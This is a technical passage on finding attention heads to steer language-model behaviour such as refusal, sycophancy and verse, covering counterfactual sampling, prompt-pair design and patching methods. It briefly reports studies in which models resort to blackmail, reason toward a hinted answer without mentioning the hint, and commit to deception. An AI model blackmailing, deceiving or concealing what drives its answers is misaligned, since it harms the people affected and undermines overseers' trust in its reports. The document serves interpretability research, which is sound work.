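2. Draw a sum for every other token from a Gumbel distribution centred on that token's logit and cut off at the winning sum, so that the observed token still wins.
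3. Subtract each token's logit from its sum. The remainders are draws that could have produced the sentence.

Running the altered model with these draws gives a version of the sentence that the altered model would have written. Many sets of draws could have produced the original sentence, so this version is one sample from the possible results.

Ravfogel and colleagues used this to look for side effects. They had GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B continue 500 openings of Wikipedia sentences by up to 25 tokens. The sentences were unrelated to the interventions' targets, so an ideal intervention would have left them unchanged. The most precise intervention, an edit to a single fact in the model's weights, still changed about 10–15% of the text. Steering vectors for honesty and gender changed more. They attribute the size of these changes to small differences in token choice that accumulate as the model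 writes. On 75 sentences placing the Louvre in Paris, a model edited to place it in Rome wrote "Rome" in only 54.6% of the counterfactual versions and often changed unrelated details.

Shared draws also help when the experimenter only wants to estimate a rate. Suppose a patch raises refusals from 20% to 25%. With 100 independent responses per condition, the standard error of the difference is about 5.9 percentage points, too large to detect the effect. If the two conditions share their draws, and the patch turns five answers into refusals and no refusals into answers, the standard error is about 2.2 points.

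The construction has two limits. First, other sampling procedures give each token the same probability as this one does but produce different counterfactual texts, so "what this response would have been" depends partly on the choice of method. Second, recovered draws bias the text toward the original wording, because they always raise the probability of the token observed at each position, as *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes. If a patch inserts one extra word early on, the draws still make the old words more likely at their old positions, where they may no longer fit.

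### Resampling from inside a response

Researchers usually study the route through the text without changing the model's activations. They cut off a response at some point, change what comes next, and have the model finish it many times.

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) test how individual tokens affect GPT-3.5's final answers on seven tasks. They generate one response by always taking the most likely token. At each position, they substitute every other reasonably probable token, sample a batch of continuations, and record the distribution of final answers. They then use a statistical test for change points to find forking tokens, where the distribution shifts abruptly. For one factual question, the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, was the most likely until the 34th token, when nearly all the probability moved to Mia Sara, a wrong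 answer. Some forking tokens were punctuation marks or spaces, which an experimenter would probably not have picked as decisive. *Forking Fast* (2026), which seeks a version of the analysis that needs less computation, warns that real forks are hard to distinguish from sampling noise when there are few samples per position.

These forks matter for scoring heads because a head that changes the model's choice at one fork can redirect the whole response, even though its direct effect covers only a token or two.

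In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured both routes on the same texts. They used 20 solutions to ten hard mathematics problems, averaging 144 sentences each, from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. To measure the total effect, they resampled the solution 100 times from each sentence and compared what followed the original sentence with what followed replacements that differed in meaning. To measure the direct effect, they kept the text fixed, blocked all attention to one sentence, and measured how much the predictions for each later sentence changed.

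The two measures agreed only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20 across pairs of sentences, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, since resampling is noisy and the measures capture partly different things. The weak agreement suggests that a ranking of heads on fixed text may not hold in free generation, but this evidence is indirect because it concerns sentences in mathematical reasoning, not attention heads.

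In their study, the types of sentence that looked important also depended on how much of the text could still change. When they interrupted the model after each sentence and forced an immediate answer, calculations had the largest effects. When they let the model finish its reasoning, sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt mattered more, probably because many of the calculations would have followed from the plan anyway.

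In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect that passes through the text. They gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and chose 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they selected a chain of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, pasted in the first sentence of the reasoning, then the first two, and so on, and sampled 100 continuations each time.

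The more of the hinted reasoning Macar and colleagues pasted in, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, without a jump at any single sentence. So the text carried the hint's influence even after the hint was gone. The size of the effect is harder to judge, because they had picked chains that ended in the hinted answer, and such a chain would probably push the model towards that answer even if it were written without a hint.

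A second experiment in *Thought Branches* suggests that a model may respond differently to text it would not have written. In scenarios where models sometimes resort to blackmail, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into the reasoning. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other contexts had effects close to zero. Sentences with the same meanings that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. Under the prose prompt, the model would not have written GCM's recorded poem, so a head's effect on later lines of that poem may differ from its effect on verse that the patched model writes itself.

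### Recovery and drift over a long response

A model's own text can also help it counteract steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical topics while steering their activations towards an unrelated subject at every generated token. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began to answer a question about probability by listing body positions, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", and returned to probability with the steering still on. It restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 responses. The four smaller models did so in less than 1%, and none of 7,892 responses written without steering contained a restart. These figures exclude cases where a model gradually returns to the topic without announcing it. McKenzie and colleagues tried to measure those cases with a judge model,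 but it rated them far higher than a human did.

They then separated the effect of the steering from the effect of the text already written. They took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of responses in which the 70-billion-parameter model had recovered, and had the same model continue from them without steering. It restarted its answer in 7–13.5% of cases and succeeded in about 95% of those. With steering on, the comparable figures were 2–3% and about 50%. The off-topic text alone could therefore trigger a correction, and steering made corrections rarer and less likely to succeed.

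It is less clear what keeps the response on topic afterwards. McKenzie and colleagues rated the relevance of steered text in 447 recoveries under three conditions. The average was 8.7 out of 100 with no on-topic text before it, 30.4 after an on-topic passage written without steering, and 54.5 for the model's own text after a restart. They conclude that recent on-topic words account for roughly half of the improvement, and suggest that the rest may come from the particular wording of the correction or from internal mechanisms that the correction activates. Selection could also explain some of the rest, because the 447 responses were chosen for having improved after the restart, while the continuations in the other two conditions were not selected for improvement.

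Models recovered most often when steered slightly below the strength McKenzie and colleagues had calibrated for their main experiment. At higher strengths the text broke down into repetition, so stronger steering doesn't simply overcome this resistance. *KV Cache Steering* likewise argues that intervening throughout generation can make the text unstable.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues apply their steering vectors only to the prompt, which avoids intervening on every new token. The effect may fade as the prompt becomes a smaller part of the context, unless the first lines are already in verse and lead the model to continue in verse. An experimenter can test this by letting the model write several hundred tokens and judging the beginning, middle and end separately. GCM uses responses of 128 tokens, or roughly 500 characters, so a test at that length could miss both fading and late recoveries.

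She can also check whether the ranking has missed heads that affect the response by changing its opening. She can compute each head's effect on the first five tokens from the log probabilities she already has from teacher forcing. She ranks the heads once by the full score and once by this early effect, then steers the top 60 heads of each list as a group. With 50 prompts and one response per prompt for each group, the comparison takes only 100 new responses.

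## Building pairs of prompts and responses

GCM scores every head on the same material, a set of prompt pairs with a recorded response to each prompt. If a head has the same activation under both prompts, patching it changes nothing, so whoever writes the prompts also decides which heads the search can find. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues build each pair in four steps:

1. Write an original prompt and a contrasting prompt that differ in one token.
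2. Have the model respond to each prompt by greedy decoding, which gives the same text every time.
3. Check with a judge model that the contrasting response shows the target behaviour and the original response does not.
4. Store the two prompts and the two responses.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues use Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a judge, which rates a different statement for each task. For verse, the statement is "The response is in verse." For refusal, it is that one response "expresses more hesitation" than another, and for sycophancy, that one points out more flaws than another. These comparisons show only that the responses differ. A cautious but complete answer expresses more hesitation than a blunt one, and Sankaranarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that several of their refusals hesitate and then answer the question. When building pairs, it is safer to ask the judge about each response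 separately ("Does this response decline the request?") and keep the pair only if it answers yes for one and no for the other.

They used the same datasets for all three models. But models differ in what they refuse, so anyone who uses the prompts with a new model should repeat the second and third steps.

### Why the prompts must line up

Because patching works position by position, it goes wrong if one prompt is even a token longer than the other. Take the invented pair "Write a speech to promote peace." and "Write a speech to promote civil war.":

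| Position | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original prompt | promote | peace | . | marker that ends the user's turn |
| Contrasting prompt | promote | civil | war | . |

The patch would insert the head's output for "war" at position 7, where the original prompt has a full stop. Every later position would be off by one, including the last few, from which the model starts writing its response. A head could then score high or low only because its outputs were inserted at the wrong positions.

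Using a single differing token has a second advantage: patching has no effect at earlier positions, because each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, which makes the activations there identical in both runs. In the haiku prompts, the user's opinion comes after the haiku, so the patch doesn't change how the model processes the haiku itself. In the style prompts, the instruction comes before the question, so any position in the question can carry information about verse.

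Two prompts with the same number of words may still not align, because a tokenizer may keep "verse" whole and split "prose" in two. Another model's tokenizer may do the opposite. The experimenter should run the tokenizer on each complete prompt, including the markers that a chat model adds, and compare the results position by position. If she can't find words that line up, she can count positions from the end and patch only those that the two prompts share. This misses the head's contribution at earlier positions.

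### The three datasets

Each dataset has 50 pairs.

| Task | Original prompt | Contrasting prompt | Change in response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | A harmless request, such as "Write a public speech to promote peace." | The same request with one word changed to make it harmful | From help to refusal |
| Sycophancy | A haiku, followed by "I love this haiku. Critique it for me." | The same text with "hate" in place of "love" | From praise to criticism |
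| Style | The system instruction "Respond in prose." and a question, such as "What is sorrow?" | The same question with "Respond in verse." | From prose to verse |

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues wrote the refusal prompts by hand. The contrasting responses are refusals, as the appendix shows, although one passage of the paper describes them as harmful. The haiku come from the Tempslibres website, whose owner gave permission. For the style task, the researchers asked GPT-4o for 1,000 questions that have no objective answer, that a model would not normally refuse, and that it could answer in about 30 words.

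The reported length of about 128 tokens is probably a maximum. Under greedy decoding, a response ends when the model generates an end token, so 50 responses are unlikely to all have the same length, and a 30-word answer takes only about 40 tokens. A maximum cuts longer answers off mid-sentence, so it is worth storing each response's length, which the score depends on, and whether the response ended before reaching the maximum.

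### What each contrast isolates

*A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) observes that such prompt pairs look like a randomised trial. The part of the prompt that carries the content is the same in both, so any difference in the activations must come from the part that changes, such as "love" or "hate". But changing one word can change several things at once, so the pair may not show which of them caused the difference, just as a trial of a pill containing two drugs can show that the pill works but not which drug was responsible.

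As with the sums that Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-J, two contrasts on the same task can pick out different components. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), a model reads a list of paired items followed by one of the items again, and has to complete the pair. Given "Anna red Ben blue Anna", for example, it should answer "red". The paper patches head outputs from this prompt into two different variants:

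- "Ben blue Anna red Anna" swaps the order of the pairs, and the right answer is still "red". A head that carries Anna's place in the list brings over "first pair", so the model answers "blue".
- "Anna blue Ben red Anna" swaps the colours, and the right answer becomes "blue". A head that carries the colour itself brings over "red", so the model answers "red".

The first variant picked out two heads in the model's first layer. An experiment with only the second variant could have missed the step in which the model selects which pair to read.

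The haiku pairs have a more serious problem, because the model agrees with the user in both prompts. It praises the haiku when the user loves it and criticises the haiku when the user hates it. If its tendency to agree is equally strong in both cases, a head that carries only this tendency has the same activation under both prompts, so patching cannot find it. The prompts differ in the user's opinion, which changes the tone of the response. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues write that the sentiment of the user's opinion mediates this task.

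The heads they found may therefore carry sentiment in general. *From Weights to Activations* describes an early "Love" and "Hate" vector that used the same contrast without any haiku. Steering with GCM's heads succeeded on only 10–30% of prompts in other sycophancy datasets, which fits this explanation, though poor transfer can have other causes.

An experimenter can separate sycophancy from sentiment by using haiku whose quality is clear:

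| Prompt | Sycophantic response | Independent response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak haiku, "I love this haiku" | Praise | Criticism |
| Good haiku, "I hate this haiku" | Criticism | Praise |

Steering that reduces sycophancy should make the model more critical of the weak haiku and more likely to praise the good one. Steering that only makes the model more negative will make it criticize both more, which is more sycophantic in the case of the good haiku.

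The refusal pairs change the topic as well as the harm. A request about peace and a request about violence would lead to different texts even if the model answered both, and a head that carries information about the topic could make a refusal that mentions violence more likely. The effects of single words should largely average out across the refusal pairs, because each pair changes a different word. This averaging doesn't help with the haiku and style pairs, where the same two words change every time.

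Features that the harmful words share, such as their negative tone, remain. In the printed example of a steered refusal, the model calls peace "a noble and important goal" and then declines to write the speech because people might think it glorified violence. The intervention may have transferred an association with violence along with the refusal. But chat models often give this reason when they refuse, so a single example is weak evidence.

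In the style pairs, verse has shorter lines, more imagery and often fewer words than prose. The model would also probably write prose without being told to, so only "Respond in verse." changes its usual format. Some of the heads may therefore respond to any unusual instruction about format.

*Causal-Steer* (2026) trains a small addition to the model's weights instead of changing the prompt. It then compares the activations on identical text with and without this addition. The content can't differ between the two runs, but the method requires training, and the addition may change more than the style.

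### One variable per task

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues draw a causal graph for each task to state what they assume about it. All three graphs have the same form:

prompt → X → response

X is a single variable that determines which of the two recorded responses the model favours. The model favours the original response under the original prompt, and the contrasting response when a patch brings in activations from the contrasting prompt. The approach comes from the theory set out in *Causal Abstraction*, where a simple graph describes a network if the network's components can stand for the graph's variables. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues call their graphs "one of several possible abstractions" of these behaviours.

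For refusal, a graph with two variables is at least as plausible:

prompt → the request seems harmful → the model decides to refuse → response

The GCM paper cites *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025), whose title suggests that models represent the two variables separately. In GCM's 50 pairs, harmfulness and refusal always change together. Patching a head that carries either one could make the refusal more likely, so a high score is consistent with both graphs.

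If an engineer steers heads that carry harmfulness, the model may treat a harmless request as dangerous and lecture the user about it. If she steers heads that carry the decision to refuse, the model may decline without misjudging the request. To tell these heads apart, she needs prompts such as a harmless request with a system instruction to decline everything, or a harmful request that the model answers anyway. A head that carries harmfulness should have similar activations for harmful requests whether or not the model refuses them, while a head that carries the decision should have different activations when the model refuses. This comparison is only correlational, so she would still have to patch the heads to confirm what they do.

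For sycophancy, a fuller graph would have separate variables for the user's opinion, the model's assessment of the haiku, and the model's tendency to agree. The haiku pairs vary only the user's opinion.

### Checks on a new dataset

The easiest check is to repeat the experiment with a second wording. For verse, the experimenter could replace the instructions with "Answer as a poem." and "Answer as a report." For the haiku, she could write "This haiku is wonderful" and "This haiku is terrible". The two prompts in each new pair have to line up with each other but not with the old pair. She then generates new responses, scores the heads again and compares the top-ranked heads under the two wordings, as she would for two halves of a set of references. Heads that rank high under only one wording probably respond to particular words. A second wording can't reveal a confound that both wordings share,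 such as sentiment, which differs between "wonderful" and "terrible" just as it does between "love" and "hate".

To test for a shared confound, she can write a third prompt that changes the suspected confound but not the behaviour. She patches each high-ranking head with its activation from this prompt and measures whether the recorded contrasting response still becomes more likely than it was without the patch:

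| Task | Third prompt | What a rise would suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | "Write a public speech to promote tourism." | The head responds to a change of topic |
| Sycophancy | The haiku, followed by "I hate this weather. Critique it for me." | The head carries negative sentiment, whatever its object |
| Style | "Respond in lists." | The head carries line breaks or any unusual format |

With the weather sentence added, "it" could refer to the weather, so the experimenter should first confirm that the model still comments on the haiku. She should also use many third prompts per task, because a single topic such as tourism might have its own effect on the recorded refusal.

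Finally, she should set some pairs aside before scoring any heads, because testing on the pairs that supplied the steering vector can make steering look more general than it is. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues computed their steering vectors from the datasets they used for their main tests, but they also tested on separate datasets.

A random split is not always enough. All 50 haiku pairs contain the same sentence about love or hate, so holding back ten of them tests the heads on new poems but not on new ways of stating an opinion. The test pairs for this task need a different template. For refusal, all requests on one subject, such as weapons, should go on the same side of the split.

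Dividing fifty pairs also leaves few for testing. If steering succeeds on 80% of 20 test prompts, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, compared with 4 for 100 test prompts. Adding style pairs takes almost no effort because GPT-4o can supply as many questions as the experimenter needs, but someone has to write the refusal pairs by hand.

*The Point of No Return* (2026), a study of deception in reasoning models, tests its heads more strictly. It selects heads on validation examples from one setting, a bluffing task, and uses the same heads in every later test, including tests in three or four other settings per model. It patches in activations from honest runs and measures how likely the model is to write a sentence that commits it to deceiving. The controls are patching random heads, patching random heads from the same layers, and patching the selected heads with activations from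 mismatched examples. In every model, patching the selected heads with honest activations reduced this likelihood more than any control did, both in the bluffing task and in the new settings.

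## Scoring attention heads by patching, by gradients and by removal

Once the pairs are recorded, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compare three ways of scoring the heads: patching each head in turn, estimating the effect of every patch from gradients, and setting each head's output to zero. All three use the same outcome, the log probability of the contrasting response minus that of the original response, given the original prompt.

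Write D(z) for this outcome when a head's output is z. Let z₀ be the head's output under the original prompt and z₁ its output under the contrasting prompt. For 1,600 heads, 50 pairs and two responses per pair, the scores and their approximate costs are:

| Variant | Score of a head on one pair | Passes through the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation patching | D(z₁) | 160,000 forward |
| Attribution patching | (z₁ − z₀) · gradient of D at z₀ | 150 forward, 100 backward |
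| Knockout | D(0) | 160,000 forward |

Attribution patching estimates a change in the outcome, while the other two formulas give its value after the intervention. Subtracting the unpatched value D(z₀) from those two puts all three on the same scale. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) defines the indirect effect with this subtraction, though it patches whole layers and measures a probability.

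### Patching every head

In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model once per pair on the contrasting prompt and stores the outputs of all heads. She then patches one head at a time and scores both recorded responses. Finally, she averages each head's scores over the pairs and ranks the heads by their averages.

Models with 13 or 14 billion parameters often have 40 layers of 40 heads, which gives the 1,600 heads in the table. A patch in layer 30 doesn't change the outputs of the first 29 layers, so the experimenter can store the residual stream from the unpatched run and start each patched run at the layer of the patch. Over all 40 layers, this saves about half the computation.

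Patching every head exactly is practical for one behaviour in one model with 14 billion parameters. Such a model needs about 28 billion arithmetic operations per token. With 160 tokens per pass, the full loop takes about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations, or a little over an hour at half the peak speed of an A100, the processor that Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used. Patching software probably adds a good deal to that. Computing time becomes a problem with larger models, many datasets or finer components such as neurons.

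The inserted activation can also be an average over many prompts. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) averages each head's output at the last token over prompts that share a relation. It then inserts the average into prompts with an uninformative context and scores the head by how much the probability of the correct object label rises. This makes scoring more like steering, which also uses averages. For verse, however, an average over 50 questions loses the head's information about the particular question being answered, so inserting it could disturb the content of the response. Adding the difference between the average verse and average prose activations to the head's output would avoid this.

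### Estimating every patch from gradients

Attribution patching replaces the patched runs with a first-order Taylor approximation. For a small change in a head's output, the outcome changes roughly in a straight line:

D(z₁) ≈ D(z₀) + (z₁ − z₀) · ∇D(z₀)

The gradient ∇D(z₀) lists how fast the outcome changes with each number in the head's output. Moving D(z₀) to the left side gives the estimated indirect effect:

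D(z₁) − D(z₀) ≈ (z₁ − z₀) · ∇D(z₀)

If the patch covers several token positions, the experimenter computes this product at each position and adds up the results.

Gradient scoring takes less compute because backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes the gradients for all heads and positions in one backward pass. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues count two forward passes and one backward pass, which is right for a pair if the two recorded responses run as one batch. If the responses are counted separately, each pair takes three forward passes (the contrasting prompt, and the original prompt with each response) and two backward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so 50 pairs take the equivalent of 350 forward passes, about 1/450 of the compute needed to patch every head.

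The February 2026 version of the GCM paper prints the activation difference as original minus contrasting (z₀ − z₁), which is the reverse of the Taylor expansion. Multiplying this difference by the gradient of D gives every head's score the wrong sign, so picking the highest scores would select the heads whose verse activations push the model furthest away from verse. Ranking heads by absolute score, or also reversing the outcome, would avoid the problem. The mistake is probably only in the printed formula, because attribution patching did about as well as activation patching in the paper's tests, which would be surprising if the ranking were inverted. Anyone implementing the method can check the sign by patching 20 heads exactly and comparing the signs of the results with those of the gradient-based scores.

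### Where the gradient estimate fails

The gradient's straight-line estimate is poor when the outcome curves between z₀ and z₁. Suppose a later head divides its attention between two positions and gives the first one 99.75%, because that position's attention score is higher by 6. A patch reduces this difference by 10, so the first position's share falls by 98 percentage points, to 1.8%. The gradient predicts a fall of only 2.5 points because the curve is almost flat at the starting point.

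Integrated gradients deals with such bends by averaging the gradient at several points on the way from z₀ to z₁:

D(z₁) − D(z₀) ≈ (z₁ − z₀) · average of ∇D(z₀ + s(z₁ − z₀)), for s between 0 and 1

In the example, dividing the path into ten equal steps and taking the gradient in the middle of each gives a fall of 98 points, which is almost exactly right. But doing this for each head separately would take more computation than patching the head. Moving all the heads in a layer together takes fewer passes, but no longer isolates the effect of one head. Even then, ten points, 40 layers and 100 recorded responses require 40,000 forward and 40,000 backward passes, equivalent to about 120,000 forward passes. For 1,600 heads, this has little advantage over patching. It is more useful for neurons, because a layer contains thousands of them and the number of passes stays the same.

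AtP* (Kramár et al., 2024), a refinement of attribution patching that the GCM paper cites, corrects two kinds of error. One arises when the patch changes a head's queries or keys, the vectors from which the head computes its attention weights. AtP* recomputes those weights exactly instead of estimating them. This helps GCM little, because GCM replaces a head's output after the head has applied its attention weights. Flat regions in the attention of later heads, as in the example, remain a problem.

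The other error arises when a head's effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head raises the outcome by 5.0 directly and lowers it by 4.9 through later layers. The true effect is 0.1, but a 10% error in either part is about 0.5, five times the true effect. AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. A head with large opposing effects then gets a high average. For 40 layers this takes about as much compute as 8,000 forward passes, a twentieth of the full loop. Because the average has no sign, it can't separate heads that push the response towards verse from heads that push it towards prose. The experimenter can use it to draw up a shortlist of heads to patch exactly.

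Sankaranarayanan and colleagues note that the gradient estimate is less accurate in the first and last layers. This is unsurprising for the first layer, because a change there passes through every later nonlinear step. These two layers contain only 80 of the 1,600 heads, so patching those heads exactly takes 8,000 passes. In the other layers, she could patch the 160 heads with the highest estimates and 100 others chosen at random, which takes another 26,000 passes. If some of the random heads have large effects, the estimate is missing too many such heads, and she should run the full loop.

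*COMPASS* (2026) scores a head by how much its contribution shifts the next-token logits, which takes a single forward pass over the dataset and no backward pass. Using so little computation suggests that the method measures the head's direct contribution to the prediction and leaves out effects through later layers. It worked on mathematics problems with short answers. In the same paper, steering the heads from which a linear probe could best read whether an answer was correct lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 40.8% to 23.6%. A steering direction can be computed for any head by subtracting two averages, but many heads have no useful effect on the response.

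### Why removal measures something else

A knockout uses no activation from the contrasting prompt, so it can't show what a head does when the user asks for verse. In the invented example below, each head adds a fixed amount to the outcome under each prompt, and the heads don't interact. Positive numbers favour the poem.

| Head | Contribution under the prose prompt | Contribution under the verse prompt | Change from patching | Change from knockout |
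| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verse head | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Constant prose head | −4 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| Switching prose head | −4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

An engineer who wants verse would do best to steer the verse head, but the knockout misses it because it contributes nothing under the prose prompt. The knockout instead gives a high score to the constant prose head. Removing that head would favour verse, but steering doesn't remove heads. The most common steering vector is the difference between a head's average activations under the two prompts. If the constant prose head has the same activation under both, that difference is zero, so an engineer who selected this head for its knockout score couldn't change it with that vector.

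Whether the model needs a head is thus a separate question from whether an engineer can steer with it, which may be why knockouts did worse than the other two variants in the GCM tests. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* makes a similar point, that removing components helps to locate a bias but doesn't show precisely which way steering should move the activations.

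The head may also never output zero normally, so a knockout can damage the model in ways unrelated to verse. This damage distorts the score when the two recorded responses differ in length.

A head may be necessary for only one way of answering. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) patched individual heads in Gemma-4-26B, a model that takes both images and text, on a task in which the relational match appears in one of two positions. A few heads accounted for almost all of the effect. Setting the three strongest to zero reduced the accuracy of the model's direct answers to chance, so these heads were necessary for answering directly. But when the model wrote out its reasoning first, its accuracy returned to 100% with the same heads still set to zero. The text a model writes during a long response can likewise give it another way to produce the behaviour, so removing a head may have a large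 effect on a recorded response but a much smaller one in free generation.

### Which token positions the patch covers

Neither the formulas nor the GCM paper specifies the token positions at which a head's output changes during scoring. The paper's patches probably cover only the prompt, not the response, because it takes the replacement from the contrasting prompt and later applies the steering vectors to prompt positions. Whether they do matters most for heads near the end of the network.

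The model predicts the first response token from the residual stream at the last prompt position, the second from the position of the first response token, and so on. No heads come after the last layer to carry its heads' outputs to other positions, so patching a last-layer head at prompt positions can change only the prediction of the first response token. The patch can't affect the other 127 tokens of a 128-token poem, however important the head is when the model writes them.

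A head in the second-to-last layer can influence later tokens only through the heads of the last layer. A head in layer 10 has 30 layers above it whose heads can copy its effect to the response. Scores summed over a long response therefore tend to favour early and middle layers when the patch covers only the prompt.

A patch at the prompt positions also doesn't test what heads do while the model writes. Suppose a head in layer 30 combines the instruction "verse" with the length of the current line to determine when the line should end. It does this at the response positions, where it isn't patched. Its output at the prompt positions may have no effect, and its score would then be near zero.

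Teacher forcing lets the experimenter test this head. She feeds in the poem after the verse prompt and stores the head's output at every position, including those in the poem. She then feeds in the same poem after the prose prompt and inserts the stored outputs. The positions line up because the prompts have the same length and the poem is identical. She does the same with the prose answer. This adds only 50 runs for storing activations, and the number of patched runs stays at 160,000.

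Patching the response positions still misses a head that uses only the poem. A head that detects long lines without using the instruction has nearly the same output after either prompt, so replacing one output with the other changes little. To find such heads, she would have to compare activations on different texts, which brings back the problem of aligning them.

Studies of short answers can avoid most of these difficulties by patching at one position. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* first scores every layer at every token position, then scores individual heads at the position of the final item, from which the model predicts the answer. For verse, a search by layer and position could show whether the effect comes from the instruction, the question or the markers at the end of the prompt.

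An engineer should score attention heads at the token positions she plans to steer. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) offers two settings, one that steers every token including the prompt and one that steers only the generated tokens. Scoring only the prompt loses little if she plans to steer only the prompt, but it could miss heads she needs for steering generated tokens.

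To find out which positions an existing implementation patches, a researcher can patch one last-layer head and compare the log probability of each response token with the unpatched run. If only the first token's log probability changes, the code patches only the prompt. If those of later tokens also change, the code patches the response too.

### Heads that depend on one another

All three variants change one head at a time, so they can misjudge heads that work together. Suppose two heads influence whether the model writes verse, and a full switch from prose to verse raises the outcome by 6. The effect of a single patch depends on how later layers combine the two heads:

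| How the heads combine | Insert one verse activation into a prose run | Insert both | Insert one prose activation into a verse run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One verse activation is enough | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Verse requires both activations | 0 | 6 | −6 |

GCM inserts verse activations into a prose run. If the response switches to verse only when two heads both change, each head scores zero even though together they control the response. This can happen when either head alone is enough to keep the model in prose. The experimenter can find such heads with the same amount of computation by starting from the verse prompt and inserting prose activations. But this reverse test misses pairs in which either head's verse activation is enough to keep the response in verse. A head that scores near zero in both directions is more likely to be irrelevant, though both tests can miss a head that acts as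 part of a larger group.

The highest-scoring heads may not form the best set, even when each head's individual score is accurate. Suppose heads A and B each raise the outcome by 6 but duplicate each other, so patching both also raises it by 6. Head C raises it by 4 independently. Picking the top two heads by individual score selects A and B, for a joint effect of 6, while A and C would give 10.

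*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) provides evidence that models contain such duplicates. Hochman et al. gave LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B prompts like "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and looked for the smallest sequence of layers that had to process the name for the model to answer "German". To skip a layer, they inserted activations from a prompt about Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English". If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers.

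In Hochman and colleagues' illustrated example, the name's representation could jump from the start of the network to layer 4 and from there to layer 8, but it could not jump from the start to layer 5. They then let the search continue into deeper layers. For most facts, they found at least one alternative sequence that also produced the right answer, usually longer and deeper than the one the model normally used. The model may therefore have another way to compute a fact when an intervention blocks the usual one.

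They also describe earlier work on "backup heads", which take over a function only after an intervention disrupts the heads that normally perform it. Backup heads are a particular problem for knockouts, where a removed head can appear unimportant because another has replaced it.

This evidence is of limited use for studying verse or refusal, because Hochman and colleagues tested whole layers instead of heads and considered only single-word predictions. A style that lasts for a hundred tokens may give the model more opportunities for redundancy, but their experiments can't show that.

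In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam et al. examine individual heads in Llama 3 models on tasks in syntax, common sense and mathematics. They find several small groups of heads that can each perform a task without the others, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, by contrast, a few heads accounted for most of the effect in all seven models tested. Vig et al. found that the separate effects of attention heads on pronouns nearly added up to their joint effect. How much heads interact probably varies with the task, so experimenters have to measure it for the task they are studying.

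She can begin by patching the top 10, 20, 40 and 80 heads as groups. Each group takes only 100 passes, one for each recorded response. If the joint effect is close to the sum of the single effects, the simple ranking is probably good enough. A much smaller joint effect means that some heads in the group duplicate one another, and a much larger one means that the heads reinforce one another. Scores for the connections between components, like those Cheng and colleagues use, could help explain the difference.

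If the heads' individual effects don't sum to their joint effect, she can build the set in rounds. In each round, she selects the ten heads with the highest gradient estimates, keeps them patched, and computes new gradients for the rest. A duplicate of a selected head should now score lower, while a head that works only in combination with a selected one should score higher. Sixteen rounds choose 160 heads and take the equivalent of about 5,600 forward passes. Choosing heads one at a time by exact patching would take almost 160,000 passes for each addition. GCM doesn't include this procedure, and the gradient estimates may become less reliable as the patched model moves further from its normal state, so she should patch the resulting set as a group and compare its effect with that of the 160 heads that had the highest initial estimates.

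## Other components and learned selections

An experimenter's choice of mediator determines how many candidates she has to score and what a high score means. For a typical model with 14 billion parameters and 40 layers, the options are:

| Unit | Number | In favour | Against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer (the residual stream after it) | 40 | Quick to search, and a common place to add a steering vector | Contains everything the model has computed so far |
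| Attention block | 40 | Separates moving information from transforming it | Heads with opposite effects can cancel |
| MLP block | 40 | Can compute new features from the information at one position | Can't move information to another position |
| Attention head | 1,600 | Moves information, and few enough to patch exactly | May carry several kinds of information |
| MLP neuron | About 550,000 | Allows very precise edits | Single effects are often too small to measure |
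| Dimension of the residual stream | 5,120 per layer | Easy to switch on or off in a mask | Concepts rarely line up with single dimensions |

Patching whole layers is useful mainly when the experimenter patches one position at a time. If she replaces the residual stream at every prompt position, the later layers predict the first response token exactly as they would after the contrasting prompt, so every layer gets the same score for that token.

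Mueller and colleagues suggest judging a mediator by how few components it involves, how widely it applies, how little else it affects and how faithfully it represents the original model. For steering, they put task performance first. If several kinds of unit perform equally well, they prefer the one that needs the fewest components and works on the widest range of data.

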